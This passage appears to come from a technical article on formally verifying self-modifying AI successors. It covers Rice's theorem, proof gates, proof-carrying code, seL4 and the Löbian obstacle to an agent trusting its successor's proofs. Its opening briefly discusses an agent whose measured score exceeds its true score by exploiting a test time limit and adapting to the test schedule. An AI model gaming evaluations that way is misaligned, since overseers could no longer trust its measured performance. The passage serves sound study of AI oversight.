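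Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the limit short for routine updates and occasionally testing with a longer one. With a limit long enough for the slow answers, the original program would have scored 6 and its first successor 5, so the gate would have rejected the update. The longer test has to include earlier versions, because the final program scores 3 under either limit and retesting it alone would reveal nothing wrong. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the agent adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

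### Building the limit into the successor

The measured and true scores differ because the time limit applies only during the test. If the computer also stopped the program after T steps in use, the slow answers would never arrive and the two scores would agree, but the original program would then be worth nothing.

Melo and colleagues recommend building such limits into AI systems from the start. A standard neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always halts. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, a verifier can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and submit every output to a "judge", a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Whether the network always satisfies the judge is therefore decidable, but finding out is rarely practical. A message of only 100 characters at 8 bits each allows 2⁸⁰⁰ inputs.

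They therefore also propose a filter that runs the judge while the system is in use and replaces any output it rejects with a standard acceptable one. Like the test in front of the registers, the filter guarantees acceptable outputs without analyzing the network. It works for any model that always halts, although the replacement outputs may be useless.

An agent that runs in a loop loses this guarantee. A language model that must stop after a fixed number of tokens always halts, but a program that keeps calling it may not. The judge also examines one output at a time, and acceptable outputs can combine into an unacceptable result. If a successor set the registers one at a time, 2 would be acceptable for each, but the pair 2 and 2 would be wrong. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

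Melo and colleagues prove less than their title claims. They write that making halting decidable also makes other properties decidable, including alignment. Rice's result for programs that always halt contradicts this when there are infinitely many inputs. A counter with one fixed limit does suffice, because a program that reads its input symbol by symbol and stops after N steps can read at most N symbols, which leaves finitely many cases to check. A limit that grows with the input doesn't guarantee this. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable system may still be misaligned, that the check may be intractable, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. They describe the article as a restatement of established theorems with no empirical contribution.

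### All finite hardware, and systems that change

In a 2026 reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita grants that AI systems always halt on finite machines but argues that verification still faces an undecidable problem. The argument relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about whether a statement in first-order logic, the standard language of "all", "some", "and" and "not", holds in every finite structure. If the statement fails in one, a search through structures of size 1, 2, 3 and so on will find the failure. If it never fails, the search goes on forever, and Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a verifier can check a safety property on one fixed finite machine by exhaustive search, but that no algorithm can determine, for every such property, whether it holds on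 all possible finite hardware.

The result is again about a whole class. If the successor's computer is known in advance, the parent needs only the fixed case. Otherwise, the parent may still find a proof for its own specification that covers every size, just as the test for 8 and 12 works for registers of any length. The fixed case can still be infeasible in practice. Gumbau Mezquita compares it to chess, where a complete search of the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions would determine perfect play, but no computer could finish it.

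Another theorem in the same paper concerns self-modification by a computable rule that turns each program into a modified one. For a semantic property such as safety, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the original and modified versions have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. This holds if the modified program's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, a program that never outputs anything is unsafe both before and after modification, and at least one safe program becomes unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

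Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can determine whether a system already certified as safe will still be safe after its next modification, and so only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The inference fails because the theorem also covers uncertified programs, and the undecidability may come entirely from them. It does in the paper's own example, where "safe" means halting on every input and the modification rule produces programs that halt on no input except possibly 0. No modified program is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for every certified program.

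For other rules the question is undecidable even for certified programs. Suppose the certificate guarantees that a program sets the registers to 2 and 6 when its input is 0. The rule produces a successor that first runs the old program on input 1 and then sets the registers to 2 and 6. This successor earns the $20 exactly when the old program halts on input 1, but the certificate covers only input 0.

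But a parent can choose the rule for making modifications as well as the program. Suppose each modification may rewrite the search for a pair in any way, provided the registers remain accessible only through the test for 8 and 12. A single proof then covers every successor in the series, however long the series is and however much the successors' behaviour changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting modifications can avoid the theorem, with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. The loss is small here, since the parent gives up only the freedom to alter or bypass the test.

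## Requiring a proof with the program

One proof about the test in front of the registers can cover a long series of successors, but someone has to find it, not necessarily the parent. The parent can require a proof from whoever proposes the successor, check it, and reject any program without a valid one. A verifier that works this way is called a *proof gate*.

### How the gate works

Suppose a gate applies the lenient register specification and accepts proofs in a fixed theory T.

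1. The proposer submits the successor's code together with a purported proof.
2. From the code, the gate writes out the sentence that needs a proof: "for every number *n*, if this program has set the registers within *n* steps, their sum is 8 and their product is 12".
3. A proof checker for T goes through the purported proof line by line.
4. If every line passes and the last line is the sentence from step 2, the gate approves the successor. Otherwise it rejects the successor.

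The gate has to write the sentence itself, because a dishonest proposer could attach a flawless proof about some other program.

The proof for the successor that tests for 8 and 12 is by induction on the number of steps. Before the first step the registers are untouched, so the claim holds. If it holds after *n* steps, it also holds after *n* + 1, because the only instruction that sets the registers comes after both tests. The proof needs to show only two things about the search for a pair: that it cannot write to the registers and that it cannot jump past the tests.

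Checking a finite list of formulas always ends, but finding a proof may not. If the successor has no proof, a proposer that tries every list in turn will go on forever without any sign that no proof exists. Even when there is a proof, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. They contrast this with the checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, which is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

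The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, shows how much longer it can take to find a proof than to check one. It was open from 1859 until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge produced a proof with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics. Volunteers certified it within a day, according to *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026).

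The checker can verify a proof regardless of who wrote it, so Tegmark and Omohundro want to demand proofs even from AI systems that nobody understands or trusts. They also want to build hardware that will not run a program without a proof. They expect neural networks to discover the algorithms and proofs, but they expect the approved programs to be conventional code because they consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify.

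A proof gate gives up only one of the six assumptions behind Rice's theorem, exhaustiveness. It always halts, answers only "approve" or "reject", takes any program text as input and sets no limit on how long the successor may run. It is also reliable, provided that T proves nothing false about programs. But "reject" means only that the submission contained no valid proof, so the gate also rejects good successors whose proposers sent no proof or a flawed one.

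### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee developed this arrangement at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and called it *proof-carrying code*. They had in mind an operating system that has to run code from strangers. One of their early examples, from 1996, was the packet filter, a small program that runs inside the system's core and picks out network messages. A faulty filter could corrupt the whole machine. The usual options were to check each memory access while the filter ran, which slowed it down, or to trust its author. Necula and Lee had the author attach a proof that the filter would touch only the memory it was allowed to. The system checked the proof once and then ran the filter at full speed.

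Tegmark and Omohundro trace the idea to Necula's 1998 thesis and say it was first applied only to properties such as type safety, which means that a program never treats one kind of data as another. They argue that the method can now go much further because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself, applies the same rule to changes in its own code.

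### The price of a proof

The best-known program with such a proof is seL4, a *microkernel*. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. In *seL4*, first published in 2009, the developers describe how they proved that 8,700 lines of C always behave as a more abstract description of the kernel requires. The proof took 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C, and roughly 20 person-years. Nine of those went into general tools and libraries, and the team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only about six person-years. Designing, writing, documenting and testing the kernel took two and a half person-years.

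In the part of the proof that linked the detailed design to the C code, the team found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automated analysis had found only 16 of them.

An agent that modifies itself repeatedly also needs a new proof after each change, and the size of the change is a poor guide to how much work the proof will take. The seL4 team needed a day to add one system call (a request that programs can make to the kernel) and less than a person-week to repair the proof. Another change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

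The seL4 maintainers now come close to requiring a proof with every new version. According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, they accept no code change until the proofs pass. The proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines, and nobody has found a violation of a verified property since 2009.

CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves like the source, took less work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it at about three person-years and 42,000 lines in Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq. seL4's page on its proofs quotes an independent test of several compilers with Csmith, a tool that looks for cases where a compiler produces wrong code. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith had found no such cases, after about six years of processor time.

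AI is reducing the work these proofs require. Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof language, reports that Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for Move, a programming language for blockchain contracts, in 39,000 lines. Claude repaired broken proofs and filled in routine cases, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies. In another project, language-model agents helped verify xv6, a 6,657-line operating system that universities use for teaching, in 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework.

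Theorem Labs had AI models translate the 1,276 statements of a logic textbook into Lean and prove each translation faithful. *lf-lean* reports that the models managed 97 per cent on their own. After people had spent about two days on six very hard statements, the models finished the rest. The company estimates that verification alone would have taken people two and a half years. Translation is a favourable case, though, because the original text already determines what a correct result is, and software could generate every specification.

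### Good successors without a proof

Reducing the work a proof requires helps only where a proof exists. If every proposer attached a valid proof whenever there was one, how many good successors would the gate still refuse?

Under the stricter specification, which requires the successor to earn the $20, demanding a proof excludes no correct successor. Any successor that earns the money does so in finitely many steps, and a complete record of those steps can be turned into a proof in T. Rice's theorem still applies, because a parent that receives the program without the proof has no general method for determining whether a proof exists.

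The lenient specification is different because "never sets a wrong pair" is a claim about infinitely many steps. Moser and colleagues compare two sets to show what a proof gate loses in such cases. Their argument applies to the registers as follows.

An algorithm can list everything that T proves and pick out the sentences of the kind in step 2. This lists every successor that the gate could approve, so the provable successors are computably enumerable.

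No algorithm can list all the good successors and nothing else. The earlier successor, which runs a program M on an input *w* and then sets the registers to 3 and 5, meets the lenient specification exactly when M runs forever on *w*. An algorithm that listed the good successors could therefore be used to list every pair of a program and an input on which the program never halts. Together with a list of the pairs where the program does halt, this would solve the halting problem.

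If T proves nothing false about programs, every provable successor is good, so the gate must miss infinitely many good successors. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add them to the first list by hand, which would produce the complete list that cannot exist. A stronger theory lets the gate approve more successors, but the same argument applies to that theory.

Moser and colleagues state the result for their own score, under which a successor improves on its parent if it outputs 1 and the parent does not. A finite run can confirm the successor's score, but if the parent runs forever, no finite run can confirm that it will never output 1. An improvement therefore lacks a proof in T only when T cannot prove that the parent scores 0.

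A counterpart of the defiant candidate runs the gate on its own text with an empty proof, then sets the registers to 3 and 5 if the gate approves and to 2 and 6 if it rejects. The gate rejects the empty proof, so the candidate sets the registers to 2 and 6, which makes it a good successor that the gate has refused. But the proposer can write out this run as a proof and resubmit the same candidate with it, and the gate will correctly approve it.

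To defy the gate permanently, a candidate must search through all possible proofs for one that would make the gate accept its own text, and set the registers to 3 and 5 if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the candidate would find it and set a wrong pair, so T would have proved something false. If T proves nothing false about programs, no such proof exists. The candidate then searches forever, never sets the registers and so meets the specification, but the gate rejects it whatever proof comes with it.

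A parent may lose little by refusing such programs, because another program that computes the same function can have an easy proof. This candidate does nothing, and a one-line program that does nothing has an easy proof. More generally, if a test can recognise acceptable outputs, a programmer can add it to any good successor to check each output before release. The successor then behaves as before, apart from the time the test takes, and the proof becomes easy.

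That remedy fails when the specification requires an answer on every input. An algorithm can list the programs that T proves will always halt, so the argument about languages in which every program halts also applies to these programs. If T is sound, some computable function returns an answer on every input but is not computed by any program on the list. The gate therefore rejects every program that computes this function.

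### A machine that defeats set theory

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation of mathematics, is stronger than Peano arithmetic, and with the axiom of choice added (ZFC) it suffices for nearly everything that mathematicians prove. Even so, it cannot settle how certain specific programs behave. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson describes the simplest kind, a program that works through all the consequences of the axioms and halts if it ever reaches a contradiction, such as 1 + 1 = 3.

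If ZF is consistent, the program that searches it for a contradiction runs forever. A proof in ZF that the program runs forever would also prove that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF has no such proof if it is consistent. A successor could run this program first and then set the registers to 3 and 5. If ZF is consistent, this successor never sets a wrong pair, but a gate that accepts only proofs in ZF will never approve it.

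Such a program can be small. Researchers write it as a Turing machine, a simple device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of instructions. They measure its size by the number of rows in the table, called states. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson announced a machine with 7,918 states that ZFC cannot prove runs forever. It searches for a counterexample to a statement that the logician Harvey Friedman had linked to the consistency of theories stronger than ZFC. Later machines search directly for a contradiction in ZFC.

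BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* tracks the record, which fell to 748 states later in 2016 and to 432 in August 2025. It fell four more times within two weeks in October 2026, and AI models helped find some of the machines and formally check them. The current record, set on 21 October, is Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine. Its tape uses two symbols, so its complete table has 430 entries.

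Part of the reduction in states came from searching a smaller theory for a contradiction. The 432-state machine, which Ligocki and House discuss, leaves out ZF's axiom of regularity. House explains that any contradiction in full ZFC can be translated into a contradiction without that axiom, so the machine halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. Ligocki warned that nobody had formally verified the machines up to that point and they could contain minor bugs. The 215-state machine comes with a formal check in Rocq.

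No one knows how small such a machine can be. The smallest number of states at which ZF fails to determine the busy beaver record is between 6 and 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20, according to BusyBeaverWiki.

Yedidia also built a machine with 5,372 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. In 2016 nobody could have supplied a proof for a successor that ran this machine before setting the registers to 3 and 5, but only because nobody had yet found the necessary mathematical proof. With the 2026 proof, and a proof that the machine does what its designer intended, a gate that accepts Lean proofs could approve the successor.

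For the set-theory machine, the parent would have to change the theory. Adding the axiom "ZF is consistent" makes the proof very short, but there are other machines that the enlarged theory cannot decide. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state example for ZFC plus an axiom about extremely large infinite sets.

Nobody would want a successor whose good behaviour depends on the consistency of set theory. The machine shows that some programs have true properties that can't be proved, but not that useful programs do. The developers of seL4 and CompCert ran short of time and suitable tools, and found no property of their programs that was true but unprovable.

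### What can go wrong after a valid proof

The reliability of an approval depends on the theory T used for the proof. For the lenient specification, T only has to be consistent. If a successor sets a wrong pair at some step, tracing its run up to that step gives a proof in T that it does. If T also proved that the successor never sets a wrong pair, T would be inconsistent.

For the stricter specification, it is not enough for the gate's theory to be consistent. Suppose we add the axiom "the set-theory machine halts" to ZF. If ZF is consistent, the new theory is also consistent, but the axiom is false. The new theory proves that a successor that runs the machine and then sets the registers to 2 and 6 will earn the $20. A gate using this theory approves the successor, which runs forever and earns nothing.

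A theory about real programs must also describe the computer that runs them, and that description can be wrong. The team that verified xv6 found a mistake in the formal model of the processor. The original seL4 proof assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct. The proof now extends to the binary code that the processor runs, but Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, still lists about 600 lines of assembly among the proof's assumptions.

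The checker must also be correct, since a bug in it could let a false proof through. This risk is the easiest to reduce. The part of seL4's proof software that checks proofs is small, and its developers note that anyone with doubts could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. A parent can then require both checkers to accept the proof.

A correct proof also does not help if the specification leaves out something that matters. *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* describes how an AI agent converted zlib, a widely used compression program, to Lean with little human guidance. The agent proved that compressing data below about a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. However, a program that left the data at its original size could satisfy the same guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover files that the program did not compress itself.

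A researcher later had Claude search the verified code for bugs, without telling it that the code was verified. Over 105 million runs, the code produced no memory errors, but the search found two bugs. One, in behaviour that no specification covered, let an attacker make the program fail. The other was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs, which the proofs had assumed to be correct.

Specifications for an AI system's conduct in the world are harder to write. Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with narrower requirements, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer, and leaving requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. They want people to keep control of writing specifications, with help from AI.

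The seL4 kernel's maintainers decide which version will replace it. A self-improving agent makes that decision itself, and may want its successor to do the same. Suppose the successor is also a proof gate, which will build further programs and run each one only if it comes with a proof in T that it meets the specification. The parent can read the successor's code and prove that it will run only programs that have such proofs. Before approving the successor, the parent also has to prove that those programs will in fact meet the specification, and the question is whether it can do so in T.

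## Löb's theorem: why a parent cannot vouch for its successor's future proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised this question in 2013 with agents even simpler than proof gates. Each agent has a goal and performs an act only if it has a proof in T that the act is good, meaning that it achieves the goal. Otherwise the agent does nothing, which is also acceptable, as under the lenient register specification. Building a successor is itself an act, so the parent first needs a proof in T that building it is good.

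In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview, Fallenstein describes how such a parent might try to justify a successor with the same goal:

1. The successor performs an act only if it has a proof in T that the act is good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every act that the successor performs is good.

T can prove step 1 from the successor's code, just as it could prove that the registers change only after the tests for 8 and 12. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. The parent acts only on proofs in T, so it needs step 2 as a theorem of T, and its designers' trust in T is not enough. Step 2 looks harmless. Fallenstein points out that the designers trust proofs in T, since otherwise they would have programmed the parent to use another system, and asks why the parent shouldn't trust those proofs too.

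T cannot express step 2 as a single sentence because, by Tarski's theorem, a formal language as rich as that of arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. The nearest substitute is the *soundness schema*, which contains a separate statement "if □φ, then φ" for every formula φ. The parent needs only the statements in which φ is "this act is good" for an act that the successor might perform. Löb's theorem determines which of these statements T can prove.

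### What the theorem states

Martin Löb proved the following in 1955:

If T proves "if □φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves "if ψ, then φ" for any statement ψ, including □φ. T therefore proves □φ → φ, the instance of the soundness schema for φ, exactly when it proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system cannot trust itself about a statement "except when it already knows the answer".

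For any open conjecture about whole numbers, most mathematicians would readily agree that if Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, then it is true. They can agree to this without knowing whether a proof exists. But Peano arithmetic can prove the same conditional only if it can also prove the conjecture.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had constructed a sentence that is equivalent, in T, to the statement that T does not prove it. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is instead equivalent, in T, to □H. This equivalence means that T proves "if □H, then H", so by Löb's theorem T proves H.

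### The proof

The proof uses three facts about □, which logicians call the *derivability conditions*. The arrow → stands for "if … then".

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. Checking a given proof is a calculation, and T can carry it out.
2. T proves "if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ". To get a proof of ψ, write down the proof of φ → ψ, then the proof of φ, and add ψ as the last line.
3. T proves "if □φ, then □□φ". This is the first fact again, but now T proves it about its own proofs.

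The first fact applies only to formulas that T proves, whereas the third is a conditional that T proves for every φ, including formulas that have no proof.

A parent cannot avoid these facts by using a slightly weaker arithmetic. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) notes that, with the usual coding of proofs as numbers, all three hold in any theory that includes IΣ₁, a fragment of Peano arithmetic that allows induction only for formulas of a simple kind.

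The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, there is a sentence L such that T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ. In words, L is "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel's method for constructing such sentences works much like the program that obtains its own text, but it uses numbers that code formulas instead of program text.

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T then proves each of these lines:

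1. **L → (□L → φ).** This is one half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. **□(L → (□L → φ)).** T has proved line 1, so by the first fact it can prove that line 1 has a proof.
3. **□L → □(□L → φ).** By the second fact, a proof of L and the proof of line 1 combine into a proof of □L → φ.
4. **□L → (□□L → □φ).** The second fact applies again, this time to □L → φ. If that formula has a proof and □L has one too, then φ has one.
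5. **□L → □□L.** This is the third fact, applied to L.
6. **□L → □φ.** Line 4 needs both □L and □□L to reach □φ, and by line 5 the first of these supplies the second.
7. **□L → φ.** Line 6 leads from □L to □φ, and the assumption leads from □φ to φ.
8. **L.** Line 7 is the very formula to which L is equivalent, so T can use the other half of the equivalence.
9. **□L.** T has now proved L, so the first fact applies.
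10. **φ.** This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any φ, true or false, and line 7 is the first to use the assumption. The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which derives any φ from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ". Here "T proves this sentence" replaces "this sentence is true", so the argument cannot continue past line 6 without a step from □φ to φ. The assumption allows that step and so makes the argument a valid proof.

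T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems that arise for agents that are part of their own environment, write it in this form:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

A parent that reasons in T can therefore work out for itself what would go wrong if it had a proof of its own soundness.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let φ be the contradiction 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T can prove that 0 is not 1, so within T this statement is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", the usual way to express T's consistency. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, T also proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is why ZF cannot prove that the machine searching it for a contradiction runs forever.

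*On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) derives the theorem in the same way, from Löb's theorem. Gödel's result came first, in 1931, and the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* keeps that order. One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add the negation of φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ. But the enlarged theory is inconsistent exactly when T proves φ, so it has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

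Giving up the third fact would not help the parent much. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* points out that the first two are enough to prove a version of Gödel's theorem for a slightly different statement of consistency.

Neither theorem shows unconditionally that T lacks a proof of its own consistency or soundness. A comment on the forum post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* makes this point about Löb's theorem, which shows only that anyone with a proof of "if □φ, then φ" can turn it into a proof of φ. To conclude that T has no such proof for a false φ, we must also assume that T does not prove false statements. An inconsistent theory proves every formula, including every statement in its own soundness schema. A parent that found a proof in T that T is consistent would have discovered that T is inconsistent.

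The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines logics that economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model what an agent knows or believes. If □φ means "the agent knows φ", these logics commonly assume counterparts of the three facts: the agent knows whatever the logic proves, knows what follows from its knowledge, and knows what it knows. They usually also assume that whatever the agent knows is true, which is the whole soundness schema. If the agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem then makes every φ provable. Logics of belief usually weaken this last assumption to say only that the agent does not believe a contradiction, but by Gödel's theorem they are still inconsistent.

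### "3 × 5 = 12"

The obstacle appears even with two registers. Suppose other programs can send the successor pairs of numbers for the registers, each with a purported proof in T that the pair has sum 8 and product 12. The successor runs a proof checker and sets the registers to the first pair whose proof passes. Under the lenient specification, the parent must prove that the successor never accepts a wrong pair, whatever the other programs send.

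The pair 3 and 5 has the right sum, 8, but the wrong product. It can be accepted if and only if T has a proof of "3 × 5 = 12". To rule this out, the parent must prove in T that no such proof exists.

T easily proves that 3 × 5 is 15 and that 15 is not 12. But this is a fact about multiplication, and the parent needs a fact about proofs. If T were inconsistent, it would prove "3 × 5 ≠ 12" and "3 × 5 = 12" as well. The missing fact turns out to be the consistency of T:

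- If T proves "3 × 5 = 12", then T is inconsistent, because it also proves the opposite.
- If T is inconsistent, then it proves every formula, including "3 × 5 = 12".

T can carry out both of these arguments, so T can prove that "T never proves 3 × 5 = 12" is equivalent to "T is consistent". By Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove either statement unless it is inconsistent. T can refute every other wrong pair by calculation, so the same reasoning applies to each, and ruling out one is as hard as ruling out all of them.

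For 2 and 6, T can prove the conditional that the parent needs, "if T proves that 2 and 6 are correct, then they are correct", but only because it can add and multiply 2 and 6 directly. In general, for any act *a*, T proves "if □(*a* is good), then *a* is good" only if it can prove that *a* is good. If T could prove this conditional for every act that the successor might consider, it would prove that all of those acts are good, including setting the registers to 3 and 5.

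The parent can still approve some successors that rely on proofs in T. Suppose the successor takes no suggestions and generates all proofs in a fixed order until one shows that some pair is correct. Such a proof exists for 2 and 6, so the search ends. The parent could simulate the whole search and turn the record into a proof in T without assuming that T is consistent, but it would then have done all the successor's work. The Löbian obstacle prevents the parent from approving the successor on general grounds, which is the only option when the work is too long to repeat or depends on what other programs will send.

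A successor would avoid the problem if it tested each pair for 8 and 12 itself. But the registers represent decisions where no such test is available and a proof is the best evidence the successor can get.

### An exact copy

The parent knew the successor's code and which theory it used, and knew that the checker worked correctly, so the parent's difficulty with the registers did not come from ignorance about the successor. The successor may even be an exact copy of the parent.

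Suppose the parent is a proof gate for the lenient register specification and is to hand over its job to a second copy of itself. T can prove that the copy will approve only programs that come with a valid proof in T. But consider a short program that sets the registers to 3 and 5 and stops. To show that the copy will never approve this program, the parent has to show that T does not prove that the program meets the specification. Tracing the program's few steps gives a proof in T that it does not meet the specification, so showing that T does not also prove the opposite again amounts to proving T consistent. This argument does not use Rice's theorem, because the parent has only one successor to check.

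The conclusion seems strange because the parent already acts on proofs in T. If it keeps running instead of handing over to the copy, it will approve exactly the programs that the copy would have approved, without ever having had to prove in advance that all of its own approvals would be correct.

A more capable successor makes matters no easier. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the obstacle under the heading of "robust delegation", where an agent builds a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals, and they describe it as an obstacle to trusting reasoning systems more powerful than oneself. If the successor's theory contains all the axioms of T and some more, every proof in T is also a proof in the successor's theory. A parent that could show that all the successor's proofs are right would have shown this for the proofs in T as well, which Löb's theorem rules out. (A parent with a stronger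 theory than its successor is in a better position, as is one whose successor may use only proofs below a certain length.)

The parent's designers already believe the missing step, but giving it to the parent as an axiom does not remove the obstacle. They could add the whole soundness schema to T. If □ in the new axioms still refers to proofs in the old T, the parent can approve a successor that uses the old T, but the parent now reasons in a larger theory and still cannot approve an exact copy of itself. If □ refers instead to proofs in the enlarged theory, that theory proves □φ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves every φ and is inconsistent. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* proposes that an agent hold its trust in its logic as a belief outside that logic, but if the agent acts on the belief, the belief and the logic together form a new system that cannot prove its own soundness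 either.

### Weaver's assistant

The same gap appears in a simpler setting, where the second machine never acts. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine M that reasons in a theory S and is permitted to perform a certain act once it has proved a sentence A. To save effort, M builds an assistant that only searches for proofs in S and alerts M when it has proved A.

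Suppose the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A. M knows that the assistant reasons correctly in S, so it can conclude that S proves A. But M's permission to act depends on A itself, and M would need the soundness schema for S to infer A from "S proves A". No other assurance from the assistant can replace that schema. M therefore has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it knows that every line will pass.

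The assistant still saves M the work of finding the proof, but sometimes M cannot even check it. Weaver describes a second case, in which M has a short proof that S proves A, and even a procedure for writing out the proof of A, but that proof is astronomically long. M then knows that it could prove A with enough time, but it is still not allowed to act, so in this case it cannot rely even on its own reasoning.

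M's designers can remedy both cases simply by changing its permissions so that M can accept a proof of "S proves A" in place of a proof of A. M still cannot derive A from the report, but it no longer needs to, because its designers, who trust S, have decided from outside that the report is enough.

The remedy has gaps. M may prove the sentence "A, or S proves A" without being able to prove either half. Anyone who trusts S would conclude that A is true either way, but the new rule covers neither the combined sentence nor the conclusion.

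### One proof and all future proofs

Suppose next that M needs a general statement, "A(*n*) holds for every number *n*", before it may act. M might know that S proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, for every *n*, and still be unable to prove the general statement. Weaver's example takes A(*n*) to be "*n* is not the number of a proof in S of 0 = 1". S can prove that each of these statements has a proof in S, by considering two cases:

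- If *n* is not the number of such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, and S can carry out the calculation.
- If *n* is the number of such a proof, S is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including A(*n*).

S therefore proves "for every *n*, S proves A(*n*)". But "for every *n*, A(*n*)" is the statement that S is consistent, which S cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. The gap between the two statements remains because S cannot rule out the second case, in which it proves A(*n*) only because it proves everything.

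ZFC has a similar limitation. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. Since every proof uses only finitely many axioms, ZFC can prove that the axioms used in any given proof are consistent. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that all its axioms are consistent together.

The same gap separates a proof that the parent has in hand from the proofs that its successor will find later. Once the parent has checked a proof in T that a particular program is good, "this program is good" is a theorem of T, and the parent does not need the sentence "if T proves that this program is good, then it is good". The Löbian obstacle therefore does not stop an ordinary proof gate from approving the successor that tests for 8 and 12.

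Approving a successor that will act on its own proofs is different, because those proofs do not exist yet and the parent cannot check them. The parent has to commit now to accepting every proof the successor may ever find. To justify that commitment in T, it needs the soundness schema for all the acts those proofs might concern. Weaver makes the same distinction between M, which only has to accept the assistant's judgement about one act, and a parent that delegates, which has to affirm every judgement its successor might make. A machine that rewrites its own code is in the parent's position, because any theorem it proves after the change should be true, and it cannot establish this even for the theorems it proves now.

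The parent could avoid the commitment by checking each of the successor's proofs as it arrives. That works only while the parent still exists, has time to check, and can stop the successor from acting until the check is done. In the interview with MIRI, Fallenstein discussed a harder case, in which an AI considers a rewrite early in its development and has to know whether the results will still be as intended once it has become superintelligent and spread beyond the solar system.

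## Where one limit holds without the other

Each of the two limits can hold where the other does not, although the proofs of Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem both rely on self-reference. The proof of Rice's theorem uses a candidate program that runs the verifier on its own text and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then φ".

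### Programs that look for proofs about themselves

The comparison is easier if we restate Löb's theorem in terms of a program. For any formula φ, let Search(φ) be the program that goes through all finite lists of formulas and halts when it finds a proof of φ in T. Then □φ is true exactly when Search(φ) halts, and Löb's theorem becomes the statement that if T proves "if Search(φ) halts, then φ", then Search(φ) halts.

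By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program that searches for a proof in T that it will itself halt, and halts if it finds one. This program halts because T can prove from the code that if T proves that the program halts, then it halts. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that the program halts, and the search eventually finds this proof.

A small change to the code reverses the result. In *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, Oberhoff (2019) uses a program P that searches for a proof in T that P never halts, and halts if it finds one. If T proved that P never halts, P would find that proof and halt. T would then also prove that P halts, since a halting run can be verified step by step, and so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, P runs forever, but T cannot prove that it does.

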